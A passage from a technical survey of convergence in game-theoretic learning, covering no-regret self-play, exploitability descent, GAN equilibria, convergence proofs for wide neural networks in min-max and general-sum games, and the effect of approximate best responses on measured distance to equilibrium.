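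The best-response distance can be computed quickly from a payoff table. If they do differ, no continuous, quickly computed improvement of distance descent can, in every game, lower the distance at every step until it reaches an equilibrium. This holds even if the method is allowed exponentially many steps, which the hardness results in the previous section did not rule out.

### What no-regret learning guarantees

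Most positive results about self-play concern averages over a run and are stated in terms of cumulative regret. A player's cumulative regret is the extra payoff it would have earned by playing the best single strategy in every round against the strategies its opponents actually used. A learning rule is no-regret if, whatever the opponents do, its regret per round falls to zero or below in the limit. Independent gradient ascent on probabilities has this property in finite games if its steps shrink at a suitable rate.

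When both players in a two-player zero-sum game use no-regret rules, their average strategies approach equilibrium. Matching pennies shows how this can happen while the strategies themselves spiral outwards. Each step changes x by hy, so until the players reach an edge, the average of y over T steps is the total change in x divided by hT. That change is at most 2, so the average shrinks as T grows. In the run starting at x = 0.5 and y = 0, x is about −0.70 and y about 0.42 after 100 steps, but their averages over the run are only about −0.04 and −0.12.

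In general-sum games, no-regret learning guarantees less. The frequencies with which the players choose each combination of actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, the players' choices may depend on one another, like those of drivers watching the same traffic light, but no player could gain by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others continue as before. Garrido-Merchán notes that authors often credit no-regret self-play with reaching correlated equilibria, a stricter concept in which players also have no reason to deviate after learning their assigned action. Reaching those requires the stronger property that a player could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another.

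*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Legacci and colleagues, 2025) points out that a coarse correlated equilibrium can even consist entirely of actions that are always worse than another available action. Suppose two players earn 1 each if they choose the same letter, A or B, and nothing otherwise. Each letter also has a wasteful version that lowers that player's payoff by 0.1 and changes nothing else. If a shared coin tells both players to choose wasteful A or both to choose wasteful B, each earns 0.9. A player who instead committed to ordinary A or ordinary B would earn only 0.5, because the letters would match only half the time. The arrangement is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. Independent gradient ascent would eventually drop the wasteful actions in this game, but the no-regret property alone does not imply that.

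If the strategies in no-regret play converge, rather than just their averages, the limit is a Nash equilibrium. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to explain why the strategies cannot converge in every game, because that would contradict the impossibility results for Nash equilibrium.

### An average of networks is not a network

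The guarantee for average strategies is awkward to use when the strategies are neural networks. A player can play the average of 1,000 past networks by keeping all of them and picking one at random before each game. Averaging the networks' weights generally produces a different strategy, even with a single softmax. Suppose Even's score for heads exceeds its score for tails by 4 at one point in training and by −2 at another. Its leans are then about 0.96 and −0.76, which average 0.10, but the average score difference is 1, which gives a lean of 0.46.

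Developers can instead train a separate network to imitate the average of past behaviour. In games with several moves, the average for each situation must weight each past strategy by how often it would have reached that situation. One such method, neural fictitious self-play, stores two million past examples to train this network.

Exploitability descent avoids averaging because its guarantee applies to the strategies it trains. Lockhart and colleagues prove that, with suitable weighting of the values at each decision point and step sizes that shrink like 1/√t, one of the strategies the algorithm produces is close to equilibrium. That strategy is easy to find because the algorithm already calculates how each strategy fares against its best response. The proof covers strategies stored as tables in two-player zero-sum games.

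Lockhart and colleagues tested exploitability descent on four games: two simplified forms of poker, a dice game and a card-bidding game. With tables, it converged about as fast as fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimisation. With a neural network, the results were more erratic, but in two of the games the network came closer to equilibrium than any of the table-based methods in the same number of iterations. In Leduc poker, which has six cards and two betting rounds, the network reached a sum of regrets of 0.08 after about 100,000 iterations, while neural fictitious self-play had needed about a million. As Lockhart and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison favours exploitability descent because it used exact best responses, which are available only in small games, while neural fictitious self-play had to learn approximate ones from sampled play.

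### One network in both seats

Lockhart and colleagues used one network for both players, as many self-play systems do. The network takes a description of the situation, including whose turn it is, and outputs a strategy. Because the players share a network, whoever trains it must be careful about which copy the gradient applies to.

Suppose two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, and the one with the larger number wins the difference. If the learner chooses w and its opponent chooses v, the learner earns w − v. If the opponent is frozen, the slope in w is 1, so the learner correctly raises its number. But if the same network chooses both numbers and the gradient passes through both copies, the payoff is w − w, which is always zero and so has zero slope. In any symmetric zero-sum game, a network that plays against itself earns zero on average whatever its weights are, so a gradient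 through both copies contains no information.

In general-sum games, such a gradient leads towards a different goal. In the original prisoner's dilemma, let p be the probability that a single network cooperates in either seat. Each copy earns 1 + 3p − p², which rises with p up to full cooperation. If the opponent is frozen at cooperation probability q, the slope in p is −(1 + q), which leads to defection. Full cooperation is therefore the best strategy for two players who must always act alike, but a player who can change alone gains by defecting. Cooperation may well be the outcome that a designer wants, but it is not a Nash equilibrium of this game.

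Developers therefore treat the opponent's copy as a constant when they calculate the gradient, and update it afterwards. This makes the opponent part of the learner's environment for one step. Garrido-Merchán warns that this treatment is correct for a frozen opponent but not for a whole training run in which all the agents are changing. Freezing one copy gives the right gradient for independent gradient ascent, but all the circling described above can still occur.

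### Making self-play settle

A small change to the update stops the spiral in matching pennies. With optimistic steps, each player assumes that its slope will change by as much as it did last time. Even's lean x then moves by h times (2y − yₗₐₛₜ), where y is Odd's current lean and yₗₐₛₜ is its previous one. Odd's lean changes by roughly −hx per step, so the correction pulls x weakly towards zero. With h = 0.1, the gap from the fair coins shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.30 over 100 steps, whereas it grew to 0.82 without the correction. Neither player needs the other's payoffs, but each has to remember its last slope.

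The extragradient method gets nearly the same result without this memory. The players take a trial step, measure their slopes there, and apply those slopes from the original point. In matching pennies, Even's step becomes h(y − hx), where the −hx term explicitly pulls x towards zero.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that a general form of optimistic learning comes within ε of equilibrium in O(1/ε²) steps. With n players, a learning rate of at most 1/(4(n − 1)) is enough, which is 1/4 for two players. Their result covers two-player zero-sum games, games made up of pairwise zero-sum contests, and two-player games that are strategically equivalent to zero-sum games, which are essentially the games whose distance becomes convex once the players' regrets are suitably weighted. They also prove convergence for potential games, such as the coordination game, whose distance is not convex, so optimistic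 self-play has guarantees in some games that the convexity argument does not cover.

Outside these classes, optimistic learning can fail. Anagnostides and colleagues cite work showing chaotic behaviour in other two-player games, and they show that in continuous games optimistic learners can fail to coordinate even when coordination is clearly in their interest. In finite games, however, they found that if optimistic learners stay away from equilibrium, their average total payoff exceeds the robust price of anarchy, a standard worst-case bound for selfish players, by a margin that increases with their distance from equilibrium.

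Regularisation adds a pull deliberately, for example through a bonus for randomising. If Even's step in matching pennies becomes h(y − τx) and Odd's becomes h(−x − τy), the spiral turns inwards when τ is larger than about h/2. With h = 0.1, a pull of τ = 0.1 is strong enough, but τ = 0.05 is just too weak. The pull does not move the equilibrium here, because it is towards the fair coin, which is already the equilibrium. But suppose Odd also earns a bonus of 0.5y for leaning towards heads, which moves the equilibrium to x = 0.5 and y = 0. With τ = 0.1, the players then settle at about x = 0.495 and y = 0.05. Reducing the pull over time removes this error, but the learning rate has to fall too, or the spiral turns outwards again.

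Other corrections need more information than self-play does. *Learning with opponent-learning awareness*, one of the methods that *ApproxED* compares, has each player calculate how its own move changes the opponent's next update. This requires the opponent's payoffs, as distance descent does. Consensus optimisation penalises the combined size of all the players' slopes, which draws the players towards stationary points whether or not those are equilibria.

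Bichler and colleagues offer an empirical guide for games outside the classes where convergence has been proven. They split each game into a part that behaves like a potential game and a part that produces cycles, as matching pennies does, and score the game from 0 to 1 by the first part's share. In their experiments, no-regret learning rarely converged in games scoring below 0.4 and mostly converged in games scoring above 0.6. First-price and second-price auctions scored much higher than auctions in which losing bidders also pay. When bidders knew one another's valuations, learning converged in the first two types of auction but not in the third. Among random games, the average score fell as the number of players or actions grew.

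## When the strategies are neural networks

Most of the players so far have set their probabilities directly. Training a neural network changes its weights, which then change the probabilities. The fourth claim on the way from Theorem 2 to self-play is that convergence guarantees still hold when the probabilities change only through the weights. Recent theorems show that they can in some games, under conditions that large networks mostly don't meet. A game between networks may also have no equilibrium to converge to.

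### Equilibria that a network can reach

Two networks can be at an equilibrium in several senses. In the strictest sense, neither player could earn more by switching to any other strategy. In a weaker sense, neither could earn more by switching to any strategy its own network could produce with different weights. A local equilibrium is weaker still: neither player could earn more by making a small change to its weights.

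When players adjust network weights, a local equilibrium may not be a true equilibrium. Suppose a player's payoff is its network's output, which equals the network's single weight θ if θ is positive and 0 otherwise. At θ = −1, no small change to θ alters the output, so the player is at a local equilibrium, even though θ = 1 would raise its payoff from 0 to 1. *GANGs* (2017) points out that when players adjust their probabilities directly in a finite game, every local equilibrium is a true one.

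Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium among all mixed strategies of a finite game, but not among the strategies a network can produce. Other theorems guarantee equilibria in games with infinitely many strategies, but they require properties such as convexity and concavity. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018) concludes that these theorems don't apply to adversarial networks.

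Matching pennies can lose its equilibrium when a network can't produce every strategy. Suppose Even's network can produce any lean except those between −0.2 and 0.2. Even must then favour one side, Odd's best response is to show the opposite side, and Even's best response to that is to switch sides. No pair of strategies is an equilibrium, and the best-response distance, |x| + |y|, never falls below 0.2. The gap in the middle causes the problem. If Even's network could produce only leans of 0.2 or more, the game would have an equilibrium, with Even at 0.2 and Odd always showing tails. Even could get round the gap by keeping two networks, with leans of 0.2 and −0.2, and tossing a coin to choose between them.

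The same failure occurs in generative adversarial networks (GANs). In this zero-sum game, a generator turns random noise into fake samples, such as pictures of faces, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real data. If the generator can reproduce the data exactly, there is an equilibrium in which the discriminator gives every sample the same score. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, regard this case as uninteresting because such a generator has merely memorised its training samples. Developers usually restrict the generator in ways that prevent exact reproduction.

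One of Farnia and Ozdaglar's examples can be checked by hand. The real data are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The generator takes a standard normal number z and outputs wz + u, where w must lie between −1 and 1, so its outputs are always less spread out than the real data. The discriminator chooses a scoring function D whose slope is never steeper than 1. Its payoff is the average score of the real data minus the average score of the generator's outputs, and the generator's payoff is the negative of that.

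In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy must be the best one against a worst-case opponent. For the generator, that means u = 0 and w = 1 (or −1, which gives the same fakes). The discriminator's best response is D(x) = |x|, because real numbers tend to lie further from zero, and this response is unique up to an added constant. The generator's loss is then the average score of the real numbers minus that of the fakes, or 1.60 − 0.80 = 0.80. The generator can reduce this loss by shifting all its fakes to one side. Setting u = 1 raises their average score to 1.17 and cuts the loss to 0.43, and larger shifts cut it further, so the only candidate for an equilibrium fails.

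Farnia and Ozdaglar prove similar results for several kinds of GAN, including the original one. In one case, with a quadratic discriminator, there isn't even a local equilibrium. But an equilibrium can still exist when the generator cannot match the data. If the real data have a standard deviation of 0.5 and w must be at least 1, the fakes are too spread out instead. The best discriminator is now −|x|, and the generator's best response is to keep its fakes as close to zero as possible, with w = 1 and u = 0, the values it already had.

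They also trained three standard GAN designs on two image collections, handwritten digits and celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator updates each. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. At an equilibrium, this extra training could not have lowered the generator's loss. In all six runs the loss fell quickly, and the pictures lost their quality completely. So the networks had not settled at even a local equilibrium, although they had been producing good pictures before the discriminator was frozen. The test doesn't show whether those games had an equilibrium elsewhere.

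Their theorems concern single networks, not random mixtures of them. If each weight can take only finitely many values, as on a computer, each player has finitely many networks to choose from, and Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixtures. But such a mixture might need a great many networks, and ordinary self-play trains only one per player.

### Losing convexity without gaining traps

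When an equilibrium does exist, training weights can destroy convexity without creating false minima, as it did in matching pennies with softmax. Suppose Even's network has a single weight θ, equal to the difference between Even's two scores, so that Even's lean is x = tanh(θ/2). Odd's network works the same way. Since x always increases with θ, a small step in θ can produce any small step that lowers |x|, so no new minimum can appear.

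What changes is the speed. The table follows Even's part of the distance, |x|, with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Starting θ | Lean x | Slope | Squared slope divided by \|x\| | Steps to the fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.33 | about 22 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.035 | 0.0013 | about 310 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.00009 | 0.000000008 | about 110,000 |

Even's strategy at θ = 10 is hardly different from the one at θ = 4, but the solver needs about 350 times as many steps.

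The fourth column shows how well gradient dominance holds, meaning that the squared slope is at least a fixed multiple of the remaining gap. No multiple above zero works for every θ, but 0.33 works if θ stays between −1 and 1. So a network can have a useful guarantee as long as its weights stay in a suitable region.

A game has hidden convexity if it is convex in the networks' outputs but not in their weights. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player minimises a loss and the other maximises it, this means the loss is convex in the first network's outputs and concave in the second's. Matching pennies qualifies because its payoff, xy, is linear in each player's lean.

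Hidden convexity gives gradient dominance if two further conditions hold. The first is that the loss is strongly convex in the outputs, meaning that it curves upward everywhere at least as much as a bowl of some fixed curvature μ. The squared gradient with respect to the outputs is then at least 2μ times the gap. The second condition concerns the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. Its smallest singular value, σ, measures how strongly the weights can move the outputs in the direction they control least. By the chain rule, going from outputs to weights shrinks the gradient by a factor of σ at worst, so

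squared gradient in the weights ≥ 2μσ² × gap

If σ is 0, this result guarantees nothing, because reducing the loss may require changing the outputs in a direction that the weights can't produce. σ is always 0 when the network has fewer weights than output numbers. For example, a network that gives ten numbers in each of 1,000 situations needs at least 10,000 weights for σ to be above 0. Even with that many, σ can shrink towards 0 during training.

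### A convergence proof for two wide networks

In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) prove that σ stays large enough in one class of games. They describe their result as the first to guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in games between two-layer neural networks.

Their games have two players and are zero-sum. The loss consists of a strongly convex term in the first network's outputs, minus a strongly convex term in the second network's outputs, plus a bilinear coupling between the two. Matching pennies has only the coupling, so the theorem doesn't cover it as it stands. It takes the required form if each player also pays a penalty to the other for leaning, so that Even earns

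xy − τx²/2 + τy²/2

and Odd earns the negative of that. This is the same pull towards the fair coin, of strength τ, that stopped the spiral in the previous section. In other games such a penalty can move the equilibrium, and the theorem then guarantees convergence to the equilibrium of the penalised game.

Each network has a single hidden layer with a smooth activation function. This excludes ReLU, the function in the θ = −1 example, although Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis expect their proof to extend to it. The guarantee also excludes odd functions such as tanh. The initial weights are drawn from a normal distribution with a suitably small variance, and the training inputs have to be well spread out. The networks take turns updating their weights, with the second responding to the updated first network. With high probability, the pair converges to an equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning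 the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant proportion per step.

The hidden layers must be very wide, with a width that grows as n³/d, where n is the number of training samples and d is the number of values in each input. For 1,000 samples with 100 values each, this is ten million hidden units, ignoring the theorem's constants. If the inputs are less regular than random data, the required width grows as n⁴, which is a trillion units in this example. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis contrast this with ordinary training of one network, where a width proportional to n can be enough.

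### How the proof works

A toy network shows why width helps. Suppose it has m hidden units, no activation function and an input of 1, so its output is

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ

For this network, σ is the Euclidean length of the vector of all 2m weights, so it reaches 0 only at the bad point, where every weight is 0. With 10,000 hidden units and weights of typical size 0.1, σ is about 14. The weights then have to move a distance of only about 0.07 to change the output by 1, so training can succeed while staying far from the bad point. With a single hidden unit, the bad point is about 0.14 away, and the weights have to move more than 1 to change the output by 1.

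For real two-layer networks, the argument goes as follows:

1. A wide network with random initial weights has a large σ with high probability.
2. The Jacobian changes smoothly as the weights move, so there is a ball around the starting weights in which σ stays above half its initial value. Gradient dominance holds throughout this ball.
3. While gradient dominance holds, each step is at most a fixed fraction of the one before, up to a constant. The total distance that the weights travel is therefore limited. For example, if the first step is 1 and each later step is at most 0.9 times the last, the whole path is no longer than 10.
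4. With enough width, this limit is smaller than the ball's radius.

The third step of the proof seems circular, because the gradient steps shrink only inside the ball, and the weights stay inside only if the gradient steps shrink. A proof by contradiction avoids the circularity. If the weights left the ball at some moment, gradient dominance would have held until then, so the path up to that moment would have been too short to reach the edge.

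To show that the steps shrink, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis use a quantity closely related to the best-response distance, introduced by Yang, Kiyavash and He. It is the amount by which the minimising player's worst-case loss exceeds the game's equilibrium value, plus a multiple of the maximising player's regret. Alternating updates lower this quantity at every step, although neither player computes it.

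The proof requires this quantity to be small at the start. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that the initial networks are therefore mildly close to an equilibrium. The theorem thus applies to networks wide enough to reach an equilibrium through small adjustments to their weights. It provides little information about training in which the weights change a lot.

They also assume that an equilibrium exists. One of their justifications is that the weights stay within a bounded region, where classical theorems would guarantee one. Bounded weights aren't enough by themselves, as the gap in Even's network showed. But an equilibrium does exist here, because a sufficiently wide network can produce any outputs on its training samples, and a game of this form has exactly one equilibrium in unrestricted outputs. This argument doesn't apply to Farnia and Ozdaglar's generators, which are restricted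 in the outputs they can produce.

### Why the networks take turns

Simultaneous updates can diverge in a game where alternating updates converge, as the penalised version of matching pennies shows without any networks. With a learning rate of 0.1, τ = 0.05 was just too weak to stop the outward spiral when both players moved at once. If Odd instead responds to the lean Even has just chosen, the gap from the fair coins shrinks by about 0.5% per step on average, leaving less than 1% of it after 1,000 steps. With alternating updates, any τ above zero is enough for convergence at this learning rate.

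Without the penalty, alternating updates only stop the spiral from growing, and the players keep circling the point where both coins are fair. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite a game from Yang, Kiyavash and He that has gradient dominance for both players, in which simultaneous updates diverge and alternating ones converge. They also cite a result that, near an equilibrium, alternating updates take on the order of κ steps and simultaneous ones κ², where κ is the ratio of the loss's greatest curvature to its least.

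The proof also uses very different learning rates for the two players. The maximising player's rate is 1/L, where L is the smoothness constant, and the minimising player's is μ²/(18L³), where μ is now the maximising player's gradient-dominance constant. With L = 10 and μ = 1, these are 1/10 and 1/18,000. The maximising network can nearly reach its best response before the minimising network has changed much. The theorem doesn't cover equal learning rates, as in the idealised self-play of the previous section.

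### Choosing inputs to a fixed network

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove a second theorem about players who choose the inputs to fixed networks instead of training weights. Someone who searches for an image that a classifier will misclassify does something similar. The networks need far less width here, 256 times the larger of their input and output sizes. Alternating updates reach an ε-equilibrium in roughly 1/ε steps, up to a logarithmic factor. But the fixed networks must have random weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to attacks on a trained model.

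The paper's only experiment concerns this second theorem. Two random networks, each with five inputs, play rock-paper-scissors, and the players adjust the inputs. In the run shown, both reach the equilibrium, where each action has a probability of one third. A penalty also applies when the players depart from those probabilities, and it alone would have led them there. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about games whose solution nobody knows in advance. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis did not test the theorem about training weights.

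### Non-convex games with mixed motives

For games that are neither convex nor zero-sum, the closest result is in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games* (Chao and Etesami, 2026). It covers games with any number of players, each trying to lower its own cost. The main assumption, the n-sided PL condition, is gradient dominance for each player separately. With the other players' strategies held fixed, the squared slope of a player's cost must be at least 2μ times that player's regret.

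It follows that if every player's own slope is zero, every regret is zero too, so the players are at an equilibrium. This rules out the false resting points of the previous section, where players stopped even though one of them was at its worst choice. The slopes also bound the best-response distance, which lies between S/(2L) and S/(2μ), where S is the sum of the players' squared slopes.

The condition permits several separate equilibria, which a convex distance cannot have. In one of Chao and Etesami's examples, two players share the cost

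(x − 1)²(y + 1)² + (x + 1)²(y − 1)²

This game has equilibria at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the cost is 0, and another at (0, 0), where the cost is 2. The best-response distance is 0.45 at (0.5, 0.5), so it has a hill between the equilibria at (0, 0) and (1, 1), as in the coordination game.

Ordinary matching pennies does not meet the condition. When Odd's lean y is close to zero, Even is almost indifferent between its choices. Even's slope is y, and its regret is about |y|(1 − x) or |y|(1 + x), depending on which side Odd favours. As y approaches zero, the squared slope y² shrinks much faster than the regret, so no fixed μ works. The penalty τ also solves this problem if the leans can take any value.

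### When selfish steps are enough

In Chao and Etesami's plain method, random block coordinate descent, one randomly chosen player at a time takes a gradient descent step on its own cost. This is close to independent gradient ascent, except that the players take turns. Gradient dominance alone doesn't guarantee fast convergence. In one of Chao and Etesami's examples, plain descent converges at a linear rate for the shared cost (x + y)², but much more slowly after they add a term that is almost flat near the equilibrium.

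To guarantee a linear rate, they add another condition. Let D be the best-response distance, fᵢ player i's cost, and ∇ᵢ the slope with respect to player i's own strategy. Rearranged, the condition is that for some κ below 1,

Σᵢ ∇ᵢD · ∇ᵢfᵢ ≥ (1 − κ) Σᵢ ‖∇ᵢfᵢ‖²

The left side measures how fast D falls when every player moves down its own slope, so the condition requires selfish steps to lower the total regret fast enough. The theorem thus assumes the third of the five claims, that self-play follows distance descent, and gives no general reason to believe it.

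Penalised matching pennies satisfies the condition with κ = 0 for any τ above zero. The earlier example of two competing firms satisfies it with κ = 0.5 if we ignore the limits on the firms' output.

When each player follows the gradient of its own cost, the best-response distance can grow. Suppose one player chooses x, the other chooses y, and both have the cost x² + 4xy + y². The only equilibrium is (0, 0), where the cost is 0. At (1, −1), the cost is −2 and the distance is 2. Each player can lower its cost by moving further from 0, and if both step at once with a learning rate of 0.1, they move to (1.2, −1.2). The cost falls to −2.88, but the distance rises to 2.88.

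### Adding everyone's best responses

Chao and Etesami's adaptive method handles such cases by changing the direction of the step. It calculates each player's best response, adds up the costs the players would have at those responses, and finds the slope of this sum with respect to each strategy. It then uses that slope in one of three ways. If selfish steps lower the distance well enough, the chosen player takes one. If they don't, the player usually follows a mixture of its own slope and a correction for the effect on everyone's regrets. In the remaining cases, the correction turns the step into plain distance descent, one player at a time.

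The first two kinds of step reduce the distance by a constant proportion on average. For the third, Chao and Etesami prove only that the distance doesn't rise on average, unless the distance itself also satisfies a form of gradient dominance. This condition fails in the shared-cost game with three equilibria, where a calculation gives a stationary point of the distance near (0.53, 0.53). The distance there is about 0.45, and the adaptive method would not move. The point is unstable, so a small nudge would get the method moving again.

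The method needs the gradients of all the players' costs, so it is a centralized solver rather than a form of self-play. A short inner run of gradient descent for each player is enough in place of an exact best response. The number of inner steps does not depend on how accurate the final answer has to be.

In one test, the adaptive method reached the equilibrium from every starting point that Chao and Etesami show, while plain descent failed. The costs in that test resemble x² + 4xy + y², with a shift and some small wiggles added. Both players' costs fall without limit as they move apart, so reaching the equilibrium leaves them worse off, as it can in the coordination game.

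Another test used Cournot competition, as in the earlier game between two firms. The adaptive method converged faster and more steadily than both plain descent and pure distance descent, whether the price fell in a straight line or with the square of total output. The straight-line case is easy because, with two firms, the distance is convex and selfish steps already converge at a linear rate, so the comparison there is about speed.

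The linear-quadratic games are closer to reinforcement learning. Several players control a shared system, such as a vehicle with several motors, and each tries to minimize a cost function that penalizes deviations from a target and the player's own effort. A player's strategy is a matrix that turns the system's current state into an action, so it is a one-layer network without an activation function. The cost function isn't convex in this matrix even with one player, but Chao and Etesami prove that it satisfies the n-sided PL condition if the matrices stay bounded and the starting states vary in every direction. They ran all three methods on games of several sizes, including one with five players and a three-dimensional state.

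Gradient dominance does not guarantee that selfish learners find the equilibria of these games. Mazumdar and colleagues found that in random linear-quadratic games, the equilibrium often repelled gradient learners. Hambly, Xu and Yang later proved that such learners converge if the system has enough random noise.

### When one player knows only the other's reactions

*Asymmetric Nash Seeking via Best–Response Maps* (Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari, 2026) reduces the information a solver needs. Player 1 knows its own cost and has a map that gives Player 2's best response to anything Player 1 might do, but it doesn't know Player 2's cost. Player 1 repeatedly looks up this response and takes one gradient step against it.

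This converges to a unique equilibrium at a linear rate if the curvature of Player 1's cost in its own choice exceeds the product of two numbers: how strongly Player 2's choice affects Player 1's slope, and how strongly Player 2 reacts to Player 1. For the two firms, these numbers are 1 and 1/2 and the curvature is 2, so the condition holds. For penalised matching pennies, the condition is τ > 1/τ, so the penalty would have to exceed 1, the size of the stakes. Without a penalty, Odd's best response jumps, so there is no bound on how strongly Odd reacts.

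If the map's predicted responses are never off by more than ε, Player 1 ends up within a fixed multiple of ε of the equilibrium. For the two firms, with a learning rate of 0.24, that multiple is 1.2. But the theorem requires Player 1's objective to be strongly convex in its own choice, and this generally isn't true when that choice is the weights of a neural network.

### How large trained policies compare

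| Theorem | Game | Network | Update rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, training weights | Two-player zero-sum, strongly convex terms plus a bilinear coupling | One hidden layer, width growing as n³/d, random start | Players take turns following their own slopes | Linear rate to an equilibrium, with high probability |
| Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, choosing inputs | Two-player zero-sum, penalised bilinear | One hidden layer, fixed random weights | Same | ε-equilibrium in roughly 1/ε steps, with high probability |
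| Chao and Etesami, plain | Any number of players, general-sum, n-sided PL | None specified | A random player follows its own slope | Linear rate if selfish steps lower the distance fast enough |
| Chao and Etesami, adaptive | Same | None specified | Own slope plus a correction from everyone's best responses | Distance never rises on average; linear rate unless the method keeps falling back on distance descent |
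| Rabbani and colleagues | Two-player general-sum, strongly convex own cost for Player 1 | None | Player 1 takes a gradient step against Player 2's best response | Linear rate to a unique equilibrium |

Large policies trained by reinforcement learning meet some of these assumptions. Suppose one model writes a prompt and another writes a reply, and the reward depends on both texts. Each model's average reward is then bilinear in the probabilities of the prompts and replies. If the two models' rewards are exactly opposed, the game has hidden convexity. Many language models use smooth activation functions such as GELU, which the theorem about training weights allows. Developers who train a network from scratch usually start from random weights much like the ones the theorem requires.

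Other assumptions clearly fail. Large policies have many layers and are far narrower than n³ units. Reinforcement learning estimates gradients from sampled play, whereas these proofs use exact ones. Developers of language-model agents usually start from a pretrained model rather than random weights. Some, like Paulus and colleagues, update both models at the same time in a game that isn't zero-sum. Self-RedTeam uses one set of weights for both roles, so the two players can't be updated separately as the theorems require.

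The final softmax layer causes a further problem. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis assume that the coupling is bilinear in a network's outputs and that these can take any value. In a language model, the reward is bilinear in the softmax probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis suggest ways to extend their proof to simple limits. A bonus for randomising could supply the strong convexity, but its slope grows without bound as a probability approaches zero, which violates their smoothness assumption.

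None of these papers measures, for a large policy during self-play, the properties that matter most for the proofs: whether σ stays away from zero, how far the weights move relative to the size of the region where it does, and whether each player's squared slope keeps pace with its regret. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis consider computing σ at every step impractical, and they list transformers (the type of network behind current language models) and learning from sampled rewards among the open problems. The theorems give only sufficient conditions, so a policy that violates them may still converge, but these proofs give no reason to expect it.

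## Measuring the distance with trained opponents

The fifth claim needed to extend Theorem 2 to self-play is that each player's best response can be computed. The NashD solver computes it by taking a maximum over a short list of actions. For a network that plays Go, the maximum would be over all the other policies a player could adopt, and finding the best one means training another agent against the network. Because that training may stop short of the best response, it gives only a lower bound on regret. The player could gain at least this much by switching policies, and perhaps far more.

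### What an incomplete search does

In the second dominant-action game, an incomplete search affects both the measured distance and the direction of descent. At the trap, (0, 0), both players always choose their first action, each has a regret of 0.4, and the distance is 0.8. If the search for a better reply stops after moving half of the probability to the second action, each player appears to gain only 0.2 by switching, so the measured distance is 0.4.

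To find the slope, a solver normally holds the best responses fixed and computes how the gains change as the strategies shift. If the row player moves a small probability a to its second action, its apparent regret falls by 0.4a, as does its true regret. The column player's apparent regret rises by 0.3a instead of 0.6a, because the half-trained response collects only half of the extra payoff. The true distance therefore rises by 0.2a while the measured distance falls by 0.1a, so the solver moves in the direction that increases the true distance.

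In this game the error happens to lead the players out of the trap. More generally, an incomplete search weakens the part of each step that lowers the other player's regret, without changing the rest. If the search finds nothing, that part disappears and distance descent becomes independent gradient ascent, which spirals outwards in matching pennies.

A nearly perfect response can still give the solver the wrong direction. If Even leans slightly towards heads in matching pennies, with x = 0.01, Odd earns 0.01 by always showing tails and −0.01 by always showing heads. A search that returns heads earns only 0.02 less than the best response, but it makes the solver move x away from the fair coin, whereas tails would move x towards it.

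The quality of the search may also vary from one set of strategies to another. Suppose training finds half of a true distance of 0.8 for one set and a third of a true distance of 0.9 for another. The measured distances are then 0.4 and 0.3, so a solver that minimizes the measured distance would favor the second set, even though its true distance is larger. A high measured distance proves that a player can gain by switching strategies, but a measured distance of zero can mean either an equilibrium or a failed search.

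### One gradient step as the response

The substitute for a best response that takes the least computation is a single gradient step of size η, as used in Raghunathan and colleagues' gradient-based Nikaido-Isoda function, described earlier. In matching pennies, if we ignore the limits on x and y, the players' gains from such steps add up to η(x² + y²). This sum is smooth at its minimum, where both coins are fair, so plain gradient descent settles there. But it is a poor measure of the distance, since with η = 0.1 and x = y = 0.5 it equals 0.05, while the true distance is 1.

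Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, if η is small enough, each player's gain lies between η/2 and 3η/2 times its squared slope. The function is therefore zero exactly where every player's own slope is zero. If each player's cost is convex in its own strategy and strategies are unconstrained, those points are the equilibria. Otherwise, some of those points may not be equilibria.

The function is convex for quadratic payoffs, even if the payoffs themselves are not, but it may not be convex for other payoffs. Even when it is convex, its minimum may not be an equilibrium. In the earlier game with the payoff x² + 2xy + y²/2, both slopes are zero at (0, 0), so the function has its minimum of zero there. The true distance at that point is 0.5, but a one-step search finds none of it.

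Calculating the function's gradient requires second derivatives of the payoffs, which take a lot of computation for networks. Raghunathan and colleagues replace them with the difference between two ordinary gradients, which is exact for quadratic payoffs. In their tests on two-player games with 10-dimensional bilinear payoffs, descent on the function converged quickly, while ordinary gradient descent diverged and the extragradient method was slow. On non-convex quadratic games, descent on the function again reached points where all slopes are zero, and most of the other methods diverged. The tests measured slopes rather than regrets, so they could not have revealed a false resting point like the one at (0, 0).

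### Training the response alongside the strategy

A longer search finds more of the available gain, but restarting it after every step of descent would be very slow. One shortcut is to keep the responses from one step to the next and train them alongside the strategies. Training then adjusts the strategies to lower the measured distance and the responses to raise it.

In matching pennies, this brings back the outward spiral that minimising the distance was supposed to prevent. Let x′ and y′ be the trial responses for Even and Odd, so that the measured distance is x′y − xy′. At each step, with learning rate h, x changes by hy′ and y′ changes by −hx. These are the updates for Even and Odd under independent gradient ascent, so x and y′ spiral outwards around zero, and so do x′ and y. Carlos Martin and Tuomas Sandholm explain in *ApproxED* that this happens because, whenever a strategy changes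 sign, the response to it has the wrong sign and must be learned again.

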